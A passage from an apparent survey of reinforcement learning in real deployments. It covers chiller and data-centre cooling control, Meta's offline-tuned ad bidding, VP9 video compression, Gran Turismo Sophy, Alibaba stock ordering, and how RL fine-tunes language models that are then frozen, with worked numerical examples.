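| Number of chillers running, in either mode | 0 to 3 |
| Number of cooling towers, and of pumps in each loop | 1 to 3 |

The best setting for each machine depends on the settings of the others. If the cooling towers work harder, they send colder water to the chillers, which then need less power. Running two chillers wastes energy when the building needs little cooling but saves energy when it needs a lot. Engineers can write rules for these trade-offs, but the rules are usually coarse.

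### How BCOOLER chooses its settings

BCOOLER uses an ensemble of ten neural networks, which it retrains every day on the data collected so far. Each network takes 50 sensor readings and a proposed set of 12 settings, and predicts the plant's average power use over the next 15 minutes. This prediction is a kind of Q value. Each network also predicts the highest or lowest value that each of 24 quantities that have limits will reach.

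Every five minutes, BCOOLER generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obey 59 fixed rules about the equipment. It then removes any combination that might push a sensor reading past its limit. For an upper limit u, a combination a stays only if

μ(a) + ασ(a) ≤ u

where μ is the average of the ten networks' predictions and σ is their standard deviation, which measures how much they disagree. Luo and colleagues set α to 1. From the remaining combinations, BCOOLER usually picks the one with the lowest predicted power use, again adding one standard deviation.

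Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45°F and BCOOLER is comparing three combinations. The figures are invented.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted highest temperature | 43.2°F | 44.6°F | 44.1°F |
| Standard deviation | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Temperature plus margin | 43.5°F | 45.3°F | 44.5°F |
| Predicted power | 412 kW | 380 kW | 395 kW |
| Standard deviation | 6 | 10 | 30 |
| Power plus margin | 418 kW | 390 kW | 425 kW |

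B would use the least power, and its predicted temperature is below the limit, but adding the margin raises that temperature to 45.3°F, which is above the limit, so BCOOLER removes B. C has a lower predicted power than A, but the networks disagree more about C. After adjusting for this disagreement, A's figure is 418 kW and C's is 425 kW, so BCOOLER chooses A.

BCOOLER explores on 5% of decisions. It subtracts the standard deviation from the predicted power, which gives 406 kW for A and 365 kW for C, and then chooses at random, with lower scores more likely to be chosen. This favours C because it might turn out to be much better than A. B stays excluded, so BCOOLER explores only settings that the networks predict to be safe.

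The filter relies on accurate predictions. All ten networks learn from the same data, so they may make the same error, and then their predictions will be similar and the margin will be small. In the live tests, BCOOLER stayed within the limits about as often as the old controller, and both sometimes broke them.

BCOOLER returns control to the old controller if no combination passes the filter or if it breaks a limit by more than a tolerated amount. Either the operators or the BCOOLER team can also turn it off at any time. At first, the filter sometimes removed every combination because the limits contradicted one another. The team also found that the old controller was taking useful actions that BCOOLER's limits ruled out. Facility managers had never had to write their limits down so exactly, and Trane helped to relax some of them.

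### Why the old controller's logs were not enough

The old controller had produced months of data, but it always followed the same rules and never changed many of its settings. The networks therefore learned to predict energy use from the sensor readings alone, so their predictions were accurate but useless for choosing settings. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds a similar gap in data-centre research, where forecasting studies rarely measure how much energy a better forecast saves.

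The team therefore tested whether the networks responded sensibly to a change in one setting, such as raising a chiller temperature by half a degree. Keeping only the most useful inputs helped, but the networks still couldn't learn how the number of pumps affected energy use. One remedy was to train them only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, even though the old controller had supplied about ten times as much. This is the same problem as the missing Sunday reminders in the first section, and here the system had to act to get the data it needed.

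A short period of experimentation might have filled that gap. The argument for continuing to learn is that the plant changes. Dirt and mineral deposits make a chiller less efficient over months, and cleaning it restores the efficiency at once. Temperature sensors drift until someone recalibrates them. BCOOLER adapts to these changes through its daily batch updates.

BCOOLER also learned to correct for sensors that disagreed. At one point, the sensor in a chiller read 2°F higher than the one in the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F, so BCOOLER learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F. But it could not determine which sensor was wrong, and if it was the one in the supply pipe, the water was warmer than the managers wanted.

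BCOOLER does less planning than the term RL might suggest. It looks only 15 minutes ahead, but turning a chiller off commits the plant for two hours because frequent switching is not allowed. The team wrote separate rules to decide how many chillers to run, so BCOOLER did not learn the decision with the longest-lasting effects. The remaining problem was close to a contextual bandit.

### The live tests

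BCOOLER was tested for about three months at each of two sites: a chiller plant serving several university buildings, and a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. It used about 9% less energy than the old controller at one site and 13% less at the other.

The team alternated the two controllers daily so that both ran in similar weather, and discarded the first two hours of data after each switch. It then compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling, and averaged the differences, weighted by how often each condition occurred. Trane had tuned the old controller beforehand, so the saving at a typical plant might be larger.

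The tests would probably have found a smaller saving at the height of summer. They took place between seasons, when temperatures were changing, and BCOOLER saved less when the weather was hot and demand was high, because machines running near full capacity leave little to optimise. The two-hour gap may also be too short if a building stores heat for longer. If BCOOLER left the building slightly warmer, the old controller would have had to remove that heat the next day.

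The figures cover only the chiller plant. If BCOOLER supplied warmer water, fans elsewhere in the building might have used more energy, which the figures would not include. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) shows how testing a controller in only part of a building can overstate savings. In its simulation, a controller cut the heating bill for a quarter of a building by 18%, but the whole building saved only 1.5% because heat leaked in from the other rooms. Of the 80 papers on commercial field trials in a review it cites, only 34 covered trials that controlled a whole building. BCOOLER controlled the entire plant, so it avoided the worst form of this error.

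The tests also can't show how much the daily retraining contributed because, as in Facebook's notification test, there was no frozen version for comparison. The measured saving grew over time, but Luo and colleagues point out that the team was fixing software during the test and that cooler autumn weather left more room for improvement.

### Was Google's data-centre cooling reinforcement learning?

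Google's data centres are a famous example of AI control, but the company has described more than one system. In *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, Evans and Gao (2016) describe networks trained on historical data to predict a data centre's future energy efficiency. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that recommendations wouldn't break any limits. People carried out the recommendations. The system combined supervised prediction with an optimiser, and nothing in the description amounts to RL.

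Two years later, Google let a system control data centre cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how the system read thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicted how different actions would affect future energy use, dropped low-confidence actions and chose the most efficient of the rest. The local control system checked each instruction again before carrying it out. The term "reinforcement learning" does not appear in the announcement, and Rawat's survey does not count Google's system as confirmed RL without a primary source that establishes it.

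Luo and colleagues, many of them at DeepMind and Google, write that BCOOLER's core algorithm is similar to the one that controls cooling in Google's data centres, and that BCOOLER builds on that work. Gasparik and colleagues add that the data-centre system improved as it gathered more data. The 2018 system was therefore probably RL with batch updating, although "similar" leaves some doubt about how often Google retrained it and whose decisions it learned from.

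A third system used model predictive control (MPC), a kind of decision-time planning in which the controller carries out the first step of its best plan and then plans again. Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, used it to control the fans and water valves that cool the server floor. The system learned a set of linear equations to predict the effects of its actions from three hours of random changes to the controls, within safe ranges. After deployment, it corrected the equations only when a prediction was badly wrong. Lazic and colleagues also call this model-based RL, which is reasonable because the system learns from the effects of its own actions.

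The savings that Google reported are harder to assess than BCOOLER's:

| System | Reported saving | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations, 2016 | 40% of cooling energy | A graph of one typical test day |
| Direct control, 2018 | 12% at launch, about 30% nine months later | Comparison with the period before AI control |
| MPC on the server floor, 2018 | Potentially about 9% of the floor's cooling cost | One-day tests compared with a week of the old controller |

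The company itself reported the first two figures, and the trade magazine Electronics Cooling (2018) noted that much of the data was still unpublished. A comparison with an earlier period can't separate the controller's effect from changes in weather, equipment or computing load. The rise from 12% to 30% may be due to learning, as Gasparik and colleagues believe, but the seasons also changed during those nine months.

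### Deployments since 2025

Khabbazi and Kircher report that advanced control is still rarely used in real heating and cooling systems. In one recent exception, RL trained offline cut energy use by 14–21% in a working data centre (Zhan and colleagues, 2025, cited in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, 2026).

Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* describes a vendor trial, due to begin in July 2026, of a system that would predict the temperature inside servers and adjust the cooling to match. The announcement contains no measured savings and no statement that the system uses RL.

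New hardware may reduce the energy that any controller can save. Parker (2026) says in *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, a post for the chip company Nvidia, that the company's newest AI servers can run without fans on coolant as warm as 45°C. In many places, outdoor air can cool water to that temperature for much of the year without a chiller. If Nvidia's claims are correct, a data centre full of these servers would have much less use for a controller like BCOOLER, which saves energy mostly by balancing the use of chillers and cooling towers.

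### When to learn and when to model

Luo and colleagues chose RL over model predictive control (MPC) because MPC traditionally needs a detailed physical model of each building, which engineers must build, check and maintain. They didn't test BCOOLER against MPC, so their results don't show which would have saved more energy.

Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, ran each method for about a month in an occupied house in Indiana. Both controllers planned a heat pump's operation 24 hours ahead, using the same simple type of thermal model. The MPC controller kept its model fixed, while the RL controller revised its model and priorities every night. The savings in the table are relative to a constant thermostat setpoint.

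| | Constant setpoint | MPC | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saved, adjusted for outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| Energy saved, adjusted for indoor temperature too | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9°C | 19.1°C | 18.3°C |
| Predicted share of people uncomfortable | 7% | 10% | 14% |
| Estimated engineering days for another house | – | 9 | 6 |

RL appears to do better on the first line, but much of its saving came from keeping the house colder, and the occupants complained three times. After adjusting for indoor temperature, MPC did slightly better. Neither difference is statistically significant. The nightly learning also produced some errors. By the end, the RL model treated sunshine as cooling the house, perhaps because the controller never experimented and so produced little informative data.

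RL's clearest advantage was saving three days of engineering, although that estimate comes from doctoral students deploying such a system for the first time. In a single house, neither method would pay for itself quickly. On one cold day, RL used 79.4 kWh, compared with 92.9 kWh on a similar day with a constant setpoint, a saving of about $2 at the local price. A large chiller plant can save far more, but RL doesn't seem to remove the engineering work there either. With BCOOLER, much of the effort that would have gone into a physical model went into a long list of limits, tests and hand-written rules.

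A learned controller makes most sense for large plants that lack a good model, change over time and can tolerate small experiments. Model predictive control (MPC) is better when a reliable model exists or the controller must plan hours ahead, for example to cool a building before electricity prices rise. A physical model can also give sensible predictions for a heatwave hotter than any in the data, while a neural network may not.

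Engineers can also combine the two by learning a simple model and planning with it, as Lazic and colleagues did. Setting up the controls for a new server floor usually took weeks, but their system was ready after three hours of exploration. Under comparable conditions, the controller built from those three hours of data also had costs about 7% lower than one built from a week of the old system's logs. For a site with no model, a few hours of deliberate experiments may be a better first step than a controller that learns continuously.

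## Advertising bids at Meta and other systems that stop learning before release

Like Google on its server floor, Meta ran a short experiment, in this case to improve the formula that bids for advertisements on its platforms. Its engineers added small random changes to live bids for two weeks, used RL to learn from the results, and released a tuned formula that doesn't keep learning in use. Bidding is sequential and worth a great deal of money, but that wasn't enough to justify run-time RL.

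### How the bidding formula works

An advertiser gives Meta a budget and a period, such as $700 for a week, and Meta's software bids for the advertiser in auctions for the chance to show an ad. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies*, Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues (2023) explain that the software calculates one bid per campaign every minute. A campaign may enter thousands of auctions in that minute, and in each one the auction system multiplies the bid by the estimated chance that the user will respond, for example by buying something.

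The problem is sequential because money spent this morning isn't available this evening. Bidding too high uses up the budget before some of the best opportunities arrive, while bidding too low loses auctions the campaign could have afforded to win. The team treated each campaign as one episode and used a discount factor of 0.9998 per minute, which gives an effective horizon of about three and a half days.

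Meta's existing formula has a couple of dozen adjustable parameters. Korenkevych and colleagues don't print it, but they illustrate the idea with a simpler feedback rule:

bid = previous bid + K₁ × error + K₂ × sum of errors so far

The error can measure how far spending is behind schedule. If 40% of the week's opportunities have passed and the campaign has spent 35% of its budget, the error is 0.05. Suppose the previous bid was $2.00, the errors so far add up to 0.50, K₁ is 1 and K₂ is 0.1. The new bid is then 2.00 + (1 × 0.05) + (0.1 × 0.50) = $2.10.

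A rule like this adapts to the market even though K₁ and K₂ never change. If competitors start bidding more, the campaign wins fewer auctions, its spending falls behind, and the rule raises the bid. RL only has to find parameters that strengthen or weaken this response where that helps.

### Two weeks of noisy bids

The existing formula always makes the same bid in the same situation. Its ordinary logs therefore have the same gap as those of the old cooling controllers, with no record of what a different bid would have won. To fill the gap, Meta changed the bids at random on a small share of traffic:

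bid = formula's bid × (1 + ε)

Here ε is a random number with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, so a $2.00 bid comes out between $1.90 and $2.10 about two-thirds of the time. The team also capped ε at 0.5 in either direction, which keeps a $2.00 bid between $1.00 and $3.00, but those limits are ten standard deviations away and would almost never apply. The noise is proportional to the bid because suitable bids vary by several orders of magnitude, and a fixed amount would disrupt small bids and barely change large ones.

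The noise lowered performance by about 0.5%, close to the most Meta would accept for two weeks. In return, the team recorded about 200,000 campaigns and 1.2 billion bidding decisions.

### Training with a penalty on untried bids

The team then used offline RL, which learns from a fixed set of records without taking new actions. A neural network estimated the Q value of each bid, and training adjusted the formula's parameters so that it produced bids with higher estimates.

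As with the Sunday reminders, the network may overestimate bids that are missing from the records. Conservative Q-learning, the method Meta adapted, adds a penalty to the network's ordinary prediction error:

penalty = α × [log Σ exp Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) for bids the noisy formula makes]

The sum covers bids within 50% of the formula's bid. Reducing the sum's logarithm pushes every estimate down, the highest ones most. The second term pushes up the estimates for bids that the noisy formula produces, in proportion to how often it produces them.

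Suppose only three bids are possible. The noisy formula makes the first two equally often and never makes the third, which the network overvalues.

| Bid | Estimated value | Push down | Push up | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.90 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | up 0.45 |
| $2.10 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | up 0.45 |
| $2.90 | 13 | 0.91 | 0 | down 0.91 |

The logged rewards keep the estimates for $1.90 and $2.10 close to what those bids earned. The records contain no rewards for a $2.90 bid, so the method lowers that estimate until the bid no longer looks attractive. The method may also reject an untried bid that would have been better.

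The weight α controls how cautious the training is. The team couldn't tell from the logs which value was best, and live tests were expensive, so it compared several values in a simulator of one-day campaigns. With small values of α, performance changed abruptly during training. With α = 1, the formula barely changed. With α = 0.1, the formula's performance improved by more than 0.5% and stayed at that level, so the team used that value on the real data.

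After training, Meta discarded the neural networks and deployed only the new values of the couple of dozen parameters. The live system ran the same formula as before, with the same amount of computation.

### Two small gains

Meta tested the tuned formula against the original twice, each time for a week and with about 50 billion ad impressions. In the first test, before launch, the tuned formula improved the main performance measure by 0.17% (95% confidence interval 0.05% to 0.30%). The second test took place after launch, when most traffic used the new parameters and a test group used the old ones. The gain was 0.16% (interval 0.03% to 0.27%).

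The second test makes it much less likely that the first result was luck. But the gain is only about a third of what the simulator had suggested, and it could be close to zero. Rawat attributes the small gain to the quality of the existing formula. The gain is in a proxy for the value of the impressions that advertisers won. Revenue also rose, but that is money advertisers paid, so it is a poorer measure of whether they benefited.

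### Why Meta did not keep tuning in service

Other researchers had used RL to choose new parameters for a controller at every step. Korenkevych and colleagues rejected this because it might require new infrastructure, increase the risk of harmful bids and make the system harder to explain. Meta spends advertisers' money through its bidding software, so advertisers want to understand what the software does. At Meta's scale, a slightly worse policy could also lose millions of dollars within hours, so the team wouldn't run a partly trained one on even a small fraction of live traffic.

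They also discuss an online bidding system by Mou and colleagues (2022), which combined a learned policy with a safe existing one and improved after each update. But that system ran a neural network in deployment and had to evaluate many possible bids for each decision, which would be expensive for Meta.

These are good reasons for caution, but the team never tested a live learner, so nobody knows how much performance it gave up. Its approach limits the possible gain because training can't find a strategy that the existing formula can't express, and offline RL is reliable only for policies fairly close to the one that produced the data.

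An earlier system at Alibaba learned from auction logs instead of noisy live bids. According to Rawat, the company had complete logs of its search-advertising auctions and could use them to calculate what a different bid would have won. It trained its policies on 200 billion simulated auctions in about two hours. In a live test with a thousand advertisers, purchases per unit of advertising cost rose by 13.01%. They rose by only 6.29% when each advertiser's policy had learned to maximise its own results, because the policies then bid against one another. Calculations from old auctions are reliable only if competitors' bids stay the same.

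### Video compression on YouTube

Learning first and then releasing a fixed policy is even easier when engineers can train on the real system without risk. DeepMind did this with VP9, which compresses many of YouTube's videos. For each frame, the encoder chooses a number from 0 to 255 that determines how much detail to discard. Keeping more detail uses more bits, and the whole video has a target size. If the first half of a video is a quiet conversation and the second half is a football match, using too many bits on the conversation leaves too few for the match.

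In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) trained a policy for this with MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of what its actions do. At each decision during training, MuZero used that model to simulate what might follow 200 times, and a neural network learned to predict the choices this search favoured. Choosing the compression level has to be quick, so the team dropped the search when it evaluated the policy, and the encoder used the network's most probable choice for each frame.

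The reward also suited training better than live use. Each attempt scored +1 or −1 depending on whether it beat the running average of earlier attempts at the same video and target size. Picture quality counted only if the policy was already staying within the target. To build that average, the method has to compress each video several times, which is practical for a training set of 20,000 clips, but a newly uploaded video has no earlier attempts to compare against.

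Mandhane and colleagues tested two versions of the policy on 3,062 clips not used in training. The table compares both versions with the encoder's standard rule.

| | Standard rule | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits saved at equal pixel accuracy | – | 4.72% | 6.28% |
| Bits saved at equal quality on VMAF, a measure of perceived quality | – | 0.53% | 1.88% |
| Cases over the target size | 64% | 20% | 16% |

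The savings are much smaller on the perceptual measure, so the gain for viewers may be smaller than the headline figure. DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports an average saving of 4% on a portion of YouTube's live traffic, but doesn't specify which quality measure that figure uses or whether the live version also skips the search. Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023) reports that the team had since extended the work to choosing how to group frames and which ones to use as references for others.

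### The Gran Turismo racing agent

Sony's racing program, Gran Turismo Sophy, also trained on the system it would later run in. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes connecting it to 10 to 21 PlayStations, each running the real game with up to 20 cars. The program learned to get round a track within hours, and within a day or two it was faster than 95% of the human players in a reference set. It then trained for at least nine more days to gain a few tenths of a second per lap.

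The game's physics were exact, but the opponents in training were less realistic. A human may brake slightly earlier for a corner than the program would, so a policy that has raced only copies of itself may hit a human's car from behind. The team therefore trained the policy against a mixture of its older versions and the game's built-in drivers.

In July 2021, four copies of Sophy lost a team event to four of the world's best players by 86 points to 70. Engineers then studied the races, enlarged the network, adjusted the rewards and opponents, and trained a new version; Sophy did not learn from the defeat by itself. The new version won the rematch in October by 104 to 52.

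Freezing the policy also let the team choose a good version. After lap times stopped improving, further training still changed the policy, and could make it slightly better at overtaking but slightly worse at a difficult corner. The team saved versions at regular intervals, tested them in set situations and raced the best against one another. A committee then chose among them, with advice from test drivers. If the policy had kept learning during the event, it could have lost a skill that the race required.

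For the longest October race, the team used one policy for the crowded start and switched to a more competitive one after 2,100 metres. Engineers had planned the switch, and no learning took place during the race.

Sophy now races against ordinary players in Gran Turismo 7. Sony AI (2025) announced version 2.1 in March 2025, and version 3.0 followed in December, according to Gran Turismo's *Real Racing Is Here!* (2025). *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) describes an easier way to direct the training. Large pre-trained AI models turn a written description into a reward function, and RL then trains a policy on it. Two of these policies raced in reverse and drifted as much as possible.

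### Stock orders at Alibaba

Alibaba must decide how much of each product to order for each warehouse of its online shop Tmall. Orders typically take five or seven days to arrive, so ordering too little today may leave a warehouse out of stock next week. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an RL policy that now makes these decisions for more than a million combinations of product and warehouse.

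The policy calculates a target stock level and orders the difference:

order = target − stock on hand − stock already on its way

If the target is 120 units, with 45 in the warehouse and 30 on the way, it orders 45. If the stock in the warehouse and on the way exceeds the target, it orders nothing. A neural network sets the target by weighting past sales and demand forecasts. In a test on historical data, a version without this structure, whose network chose the order directly, ran out of stock on an additional 10.1% of days and held stock for about six days longer.

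Alibaba can train the policy by replaying 90 days of demand because demand for a product doesn't depend much on how many units are in the warehouse. If 20 people wanted an item on Tuesday, the simulator can work out what would have happened with 10 units in stock or with 50. Meta had no such record of what other bids would have earned, so it had to experiment. The main gap in Alibaba's data is demand after a product sells out, which the company estimates from the time of day when it sold out.

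The company aims to retrain the policy about every six weeks, which makes this a very slow form of batch updating. Much faster updates would be difficult with the current process, because training with one group of settings takes about 24 hours, and the team tried ten groups one after another for its historical test.

The first live trial, in July 2024, cut the time that products stayed in stock by 9.53 days. But Alibaba had chosen products with serious stock problems, and some of those might have improved anyway. A broader comparison in April 2025 found that the time fell by one day for imported products and two for domestic ones, with no clear change in how often they sold out. Xie and colleagues compared real results under the new policy with a simulation of the old one, so errors in the simulation could have affected the estimate. Alibaba estimates that the new policy saves about 13.3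 million yuan (roughly $2 million) a year in financing costs.

### Why a fixed policy was enough

In three of these cases, engineers could find out what untried actions would do without experimenting on customers. DeepMind used the encoder, Sony used the game, and Alibaba used records of demand. Meta had no such source of information, so it ran one short experiment. Yahoo also had none for the new articles on its news panel.

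The problems also changed slowly, or changed in ways that a fixed policy could handle. Gazi and colleagues point out that Sophy faced different opponents in each race, but the controls, goal and physics stayed the same. VP9 receives new videos but compresses them by the same rules. A policy can respond to a new situation without further learning if its inputs describe that situation and its training covered similar ones.

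The harm that mistakes could do was the deciding factor at Meta, but not everywhere. A bad turn in a video game does little harm, so Sony could have let Sophy explore after release. It had little reason to, because the program could get the same experience faster in training.

Robots that handle everyday objects are a harder case because they meet more varied situations than their training data cover, and their mistakes can break things. In *Learning While Deploying* (2026), a fleet of robots starts with a policy trained on data that people collected, then keeps improving it in service through RL on their own experience. The rewards may still require human work. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which describes shared learning across 96 robots, operators recorded whether each attempt had succeeded and reset the scene for the next one.

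*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) describes a more cautious system, which updates in batches and adopts a new version only if it performs better on the skills it was trained for. The success rate on three real tasks rose from 38.3% to 50.0%.

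## Language models trained with reinforcement learning and then frozen

Most language models, like Gran Turismo Sophy, have finished learning by the time they reach users. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the usual arrangement. Users may assume otherwise because a chatbot will often correct a mistake once they complain. Exceptions include Cursor's coding models, which the company retrains on live use every few hours. Several recent research methods also make it harder to distinguish frozen models from ones that keep learning.

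### How RL fine-tuning changes a model

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A neural network takes the text so far as input and calculates a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The program converts the logits into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. In RL terms, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action and the network is the policy. Before RL, developers train the network to predict ordinary text and to imitate good answers.

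RL fine-tuning needs a source of reward. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) gives OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT as the classic example. OpenAI first trained the model on human demonstrations. It then trained a second network, the reward model, on people's comparisons of answers, and used RL to make the first model's answers score higher. For mathematics and programming, developers can use a checker instead of a reward model. A checker is a program that compares the final answer with the known one or runs tests on the code.

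*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It is a policy gradient method that needs no separate network to estimate the baseline. Instead, it samples several answers to the same question and compares them with one another:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

Suppose a model is asked how many whole numbers divide 360 exactly. The correct answer is 24. The model samples four answers, and a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one of the four is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

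| Sampled answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 18 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 18 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 0 | −0.58 |

Training makes every token of the first answer more likely and every token of the other three less likely. This is a crude way to assign credit. The last answer may have correctly factored 360 into 2³ × 3² × 5 and then forgotten the 5, but its correct steps get the same penalty as the mistake. Those steps also appear in correct answers, where training rewards them, so over many samples the unfair penalties should partly cancel out.

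GRPO limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. For each token it calculates r, the token's new probability divided by its old one, and maximises

min(r × advantage, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage)

where "clip" keeps r within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, a token in the correct answer that had a probability of 0.30 gets no further push once it reaches 0.36. A separate penalty keeps the model close to a reference version.

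If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions where nearly all the answers got the same result. If one answer in 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.9, compared with 1 when half of them are correct. Some researchers leave out the division, which reduces those figures to 0.94 and 0.5. However, this gives less weight to hard questions that the model has only just begun to solve, which may be the most useful.

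### The scale of RL training in 2026

RL used to be a small final step. Lambert compares the computing time that three developers spent on it, in hours of use of one graphics processor (GPU):

| Model | Pre-training | RL | RL as a multiple of pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 0.05 |
| Beam, October 2026 | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 1.7 |
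| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | about 0.11 million | about 0.44 million | about 4 |

The pre-training figure for Inkling 2 Small is an estimate, because its developer did not report how many processors it used. Generating answers takes up much of RL's time, so RL's share of the calculations is smaller than its share of the hours. The change since R1 is still very large. Lambert also cites an estimate that RL and other training after pre-training grew from 5% to 55% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing between early 2024 and late 2026.

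Beam's RL run produced more than 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks, or about 40 per second. A company could hardly collect that much experience from users without exposing them to many failures.

### What happens when a user asks a question

Suppose a user asks the released model how many whole numbers divide 500. The network calculates logits from the user's text, the program draws a token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. No checker marks the answer, and the weights don't change. If the user clicks "thumbs down", the company may save the click and use it to train a later model, but the current model answers the next user with the same weights.

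The draws are random, so another user might get a different answer to the same question. The system does not use the results to find out which draws work better, so this randomness is not exploration.

| | Language model trained with RL, then frozen | Run-time RL |
|---|---|---|
| Source of reward | A checker or reward model, applied to practice tasks | Results of the system's own choices in service, such as clicks or steps walked |
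| What changes | The network's weights | Whatever the system learns with, such as counts, a table of values or regression weights |
| When | Before release | During service, often within seconds or minutes |
| Who bears the cost of exploration | The developer, mostly in computing time | Users and the business |
| How developers test it | They test one fixed version before releasing it | They test the learning procedure beforehand, then monitor a policy that keeps changing |

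Generating the three wrong answers in the example with 360 used only a little electricity, but when HeartSteps explores, it may send someone an unhelpful message at a bad moment.

The last row gives developers a strong reason to freeze a model, because users then get the same version that the developers tested. Testing still can't guarantee how the model will behave in use, because its behaviour depends on its input as well as its weights, and that input may include a long history that no test covered.

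### Adapting within a conversation

Suppose the model answers that 500 has 9 divisors, and the user replies that it missed one of the factors of 5. The model will probably correct itself and may do better on similar questions in the same conversation. Its weights haven't changed, but the correction is now part of its input. In a new conversation, it may make the same mistake again. If an assistant saves notes and inserts them into later conversations, those notes also change only the input, not the weights.

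The policy is still frozen by the test in the first section, because there is no update step to cut off from its rewards. But a frozen model given a record of its past actions and rewards could, in principle, carry out a bandit algorithm. If language models did this well, calling them frozen would be technically correct but misleading.

The evidence so far suggests that frozen language models often explore badly. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested three sizes of Google's Gemma2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each model was given a description of ten coloured buttons with unknown average rewards and had 50 presses, with its earlier presses and rewards in the prompt. The smallest model tried an average of four buttons, and the two larger ones tried 6.5. The models usually settled on the best button they had found in the first ten presses or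 so, which meant they could miss a better one they hadn't tried.

When the team asked the largest model to calculate an upper confidence bound for each button and act on the result, it identified the right button 87% of the time. But even when its calculation was correct, 64% of the time it chose the best of the buttons it had already tried instead of the one with the highest bound. In the 2026 version of the paper, Schmied and colleagues found similar biases in Llama3 and Qwen2.5.

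Making the models try every button at the start improved their results considerably, so they seem better at using information than at gathering it. RL fine-tuning also helped the smallest model explore more. It tried about half of the buttons after fine-tuning, and 70% when training included an extra reward for pressing untried buttons.

Newer models show similar problems. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 choose repeatedly between two planets that might contain gold. When both planets had gold 25% of the time, DeepSeek switched after only 3% of failures at the least random setting. In 97% of its runs, it made at least four-fifths of its visits to one planet. This didn't reduce its expected earnings, since the planets were equally good. When one planet had gold 75% of the time, all three models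 usually found it and earned nearly the maximum. However, they also tended to pick that planet first, which made the test easier. The models had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't write out any reasoning.

In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) found that the names of the actions can matter more than the rewards. In one test, models repeatedly chose among three fields to get the largest harvest. The table shows regret on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best field) to 1 (always choosing the worst).

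| | Random labels | Correct rank labels | Swapped rank labels | Swapped land names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Upper confidence bound | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

When the land names were swapped, the best field was called "Arid Desert" and the worst was called "Productive Grassland". OLMo chose the grassland almost every time, despite its poor harvests. Gemini matched the bandit algorithm in this test, but its regret rose to 0.56 in a similar one about recommending clothes. The models also explored more when all the rewards were negative, although subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change which action is best.

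None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may do much better. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) cites research in which models with a "thinking" mode behaved more like people in simple bandit tasks but still struggled to explore in complex ones. It also cites evidence that building a classical exploration algorithm into the system works better than relying on a prompt to produce one. For a product that has to learn which of several messages works best, a few lines of bandit code are cheaper and more predictable than a language model. The language model can still write the messages or interpret the replies.

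### Picking the best of several answers

Another way to get better results from fixed weights is to sample several answers and have a scorer choose one. If each answer has a probability p of being correct and the scorer never makes a mistake, the chance of success with n answers is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.25, the chance that at least one answer is correct is 68% for four answers and 99% for sixteen. The extra answers take more computing time, and a real scorer may choose a wrong one. For the four answers about 360, a checker would pick 24, but a majority vote would pick 18.

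This is search, like AlphaZero's simulations during a match. The scores determine which answer the user sees, but the model is just as likely to make a mistake on the next question. *MELD* (2026) also distinguishes extra computation from training, noting that the early discovery systems FunSearch and AlphaEvolve repeatedly generated and selected candidates using a fixed model. Their later candidates built on earlier ones, so the results could keep improving without any change to the model.

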